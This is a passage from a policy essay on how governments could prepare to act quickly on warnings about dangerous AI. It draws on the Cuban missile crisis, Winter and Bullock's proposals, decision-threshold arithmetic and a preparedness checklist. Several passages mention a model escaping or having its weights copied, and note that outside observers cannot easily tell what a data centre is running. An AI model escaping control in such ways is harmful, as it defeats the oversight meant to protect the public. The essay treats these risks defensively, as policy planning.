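The comparison is about right on speed. President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and about fifteen people shaped the American response. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to come into force.

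But Kennedy's advisers could decide quickly because others had spent years preparing. The United States already had spy planes, analysts who could recognise a missile site, and a navy able to enforce a blockade. American forces could later photograph the missiles leaving on ships. By contrast, a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is running a model for customers or training a dangerous successor, and nobody can watch a company delete every copy of a model.

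The Cuban missile crisis also shows the risks of improvising. Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba on 27 October 1962, and messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline the following year. American players in RAND's cyberattack exercise wanted a similar back channel to China in place before any crisis over an escaped AI.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue instead that governments can't wait until the danger is obvious, because hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible, lawful powers takes years. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They say even a 5% chance that a measure would help with such an important technology would justify its cost.

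They propose measures that would mostly place little burden on developers, including reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights, and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call up. They estimate that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That probably understates the work behind each email, but that work is still tiny compared with training a model.

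The evidence favours Winter and Bullock on staff and testing. Even the faster federal hiring routes could take up all of a three-month deal. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, had almost unlimited money and years of earlier work on the underlying methods, and it still took about seven months from launch to the first authorised vaccine.

Diplomacy can move faster, because leaders can reach a rough agreement without a large new institution. Preparing for an improvised deal therefore makes sense, as long as governments don't expect to make up for years without testers in three months. The two approaches also overlap, since a list of the largest data centres or a trained team of inspectors takes time to prepare and would be useful on the first day of a crisis.

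Winter and Bullock deliberately left out a large expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They fear that a government could use such powers to punish its opponents, and point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic during its contract dispute with the company. That worry is reasonable, but officials found a power to use in June anyway, although Bullock doubted its legal basis. A narrow emergency power that expires quickly and requires published reasons seems safer than leaving officials to adapt whatever existing law comes closest to fitting.

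### How hasty action can do harm

Acting can be worse than doing nothing. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from trusted defenders for at least 14 days, although Anthropic found that other models could reproduce what Amazon had found with Fable. If that is right, the directive deprived defenders of a good tool while doing little to hinder attackers.

Officials who approve a list of recipients for selective access also decide which companies can protect themselves first and which get the best model for ordinary work. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* says the limited release left Europe unprotected because, unlike Britain, it had no trusted body for testing sensitive models. Having such a body helps but doesn't guarantee access. Britain temporarily lost access to new models in September.

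A warning could also speed up a race to build AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising and found that such races were destabilising. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A moderator's judgement in a game is weak evidence about the real odds, but the session shows how a quick move against one danger can create another that the players hadn't planned for.

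Officials can use a simple calculation to sort responses by risk. Let p be the probability that a warning is right, B the net benefit of acting if it is right, and L the net loss from acting if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)L, or B/L > (1 − p)/p. If a developer's warning means a 25% chance of danger, as in the earlier invented example, the benefit must be more than three times the loss. If a government test raises the chance to 73%, the benefit must be more than about 0.4 times the loss.

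Officials could reasonably ask a company to wait a week based on a warning alone, since a short delay does little harm and the company can resume afterwards. They should usually want a test result before taking a product away from everyone. But if a model is already escaping or thieves are copying its weights, waiting for the test could do more harm than a mistaken shutdown.

Preparing plans in advance should reduce the harm, because people can debate side effects before they have to act quickly. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that governments set up a framework for such decisions before AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks emerge. For example, an agreed way to judge jailbreaks would have helped in June.

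But preparation also makes bad ideas easier to carry out. The surveillance proposals behind the PATRIOT Act were ready in 2001, and many Americans came to think they went too far. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with new tools may look for reasons to use them, and their answer is oversight by elected politicians. It would also help if emergency measures ended automatically unless officials justified them again, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would.

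### What has to exist beforehand

For a warning to be usable within weeks, a government would need most of these in place before it arrived:

- an AI expert on call at any hour, who can reach both technical staff and a senior decision-maker;
- agreed triggers that link particular test results to particular responses, including who decides and when the response ends;
- government testers who already have clearances, equipment and legal permission to examine an internal model;
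- a list of defenders at home and abroad who would get a dangerous model early, with contracts and security checks complete;
- a map of which infrastructure is most exposed, and a tested way to isolate it without shutting down everything else;
- a narrow legal power to restrict internal use, with quick review by a court;
- a draft agreement under which several developers could slow down together without breaking competition law, and a way to check that they had;
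- a working channel to China.

A few capable officials could draft the triggers, the list of defenders and the agreement between developers in a couple of months, at almost no cost. They could then test the drafts in a two-hour exercise and fix the obvious problems. They cannot secure the legal power without Congress or set up the channel without China's cooperation. The testers and the infrastructure work would take longest, so a government that expects a serious warning in 2027 or 2028 has reason to start with those.
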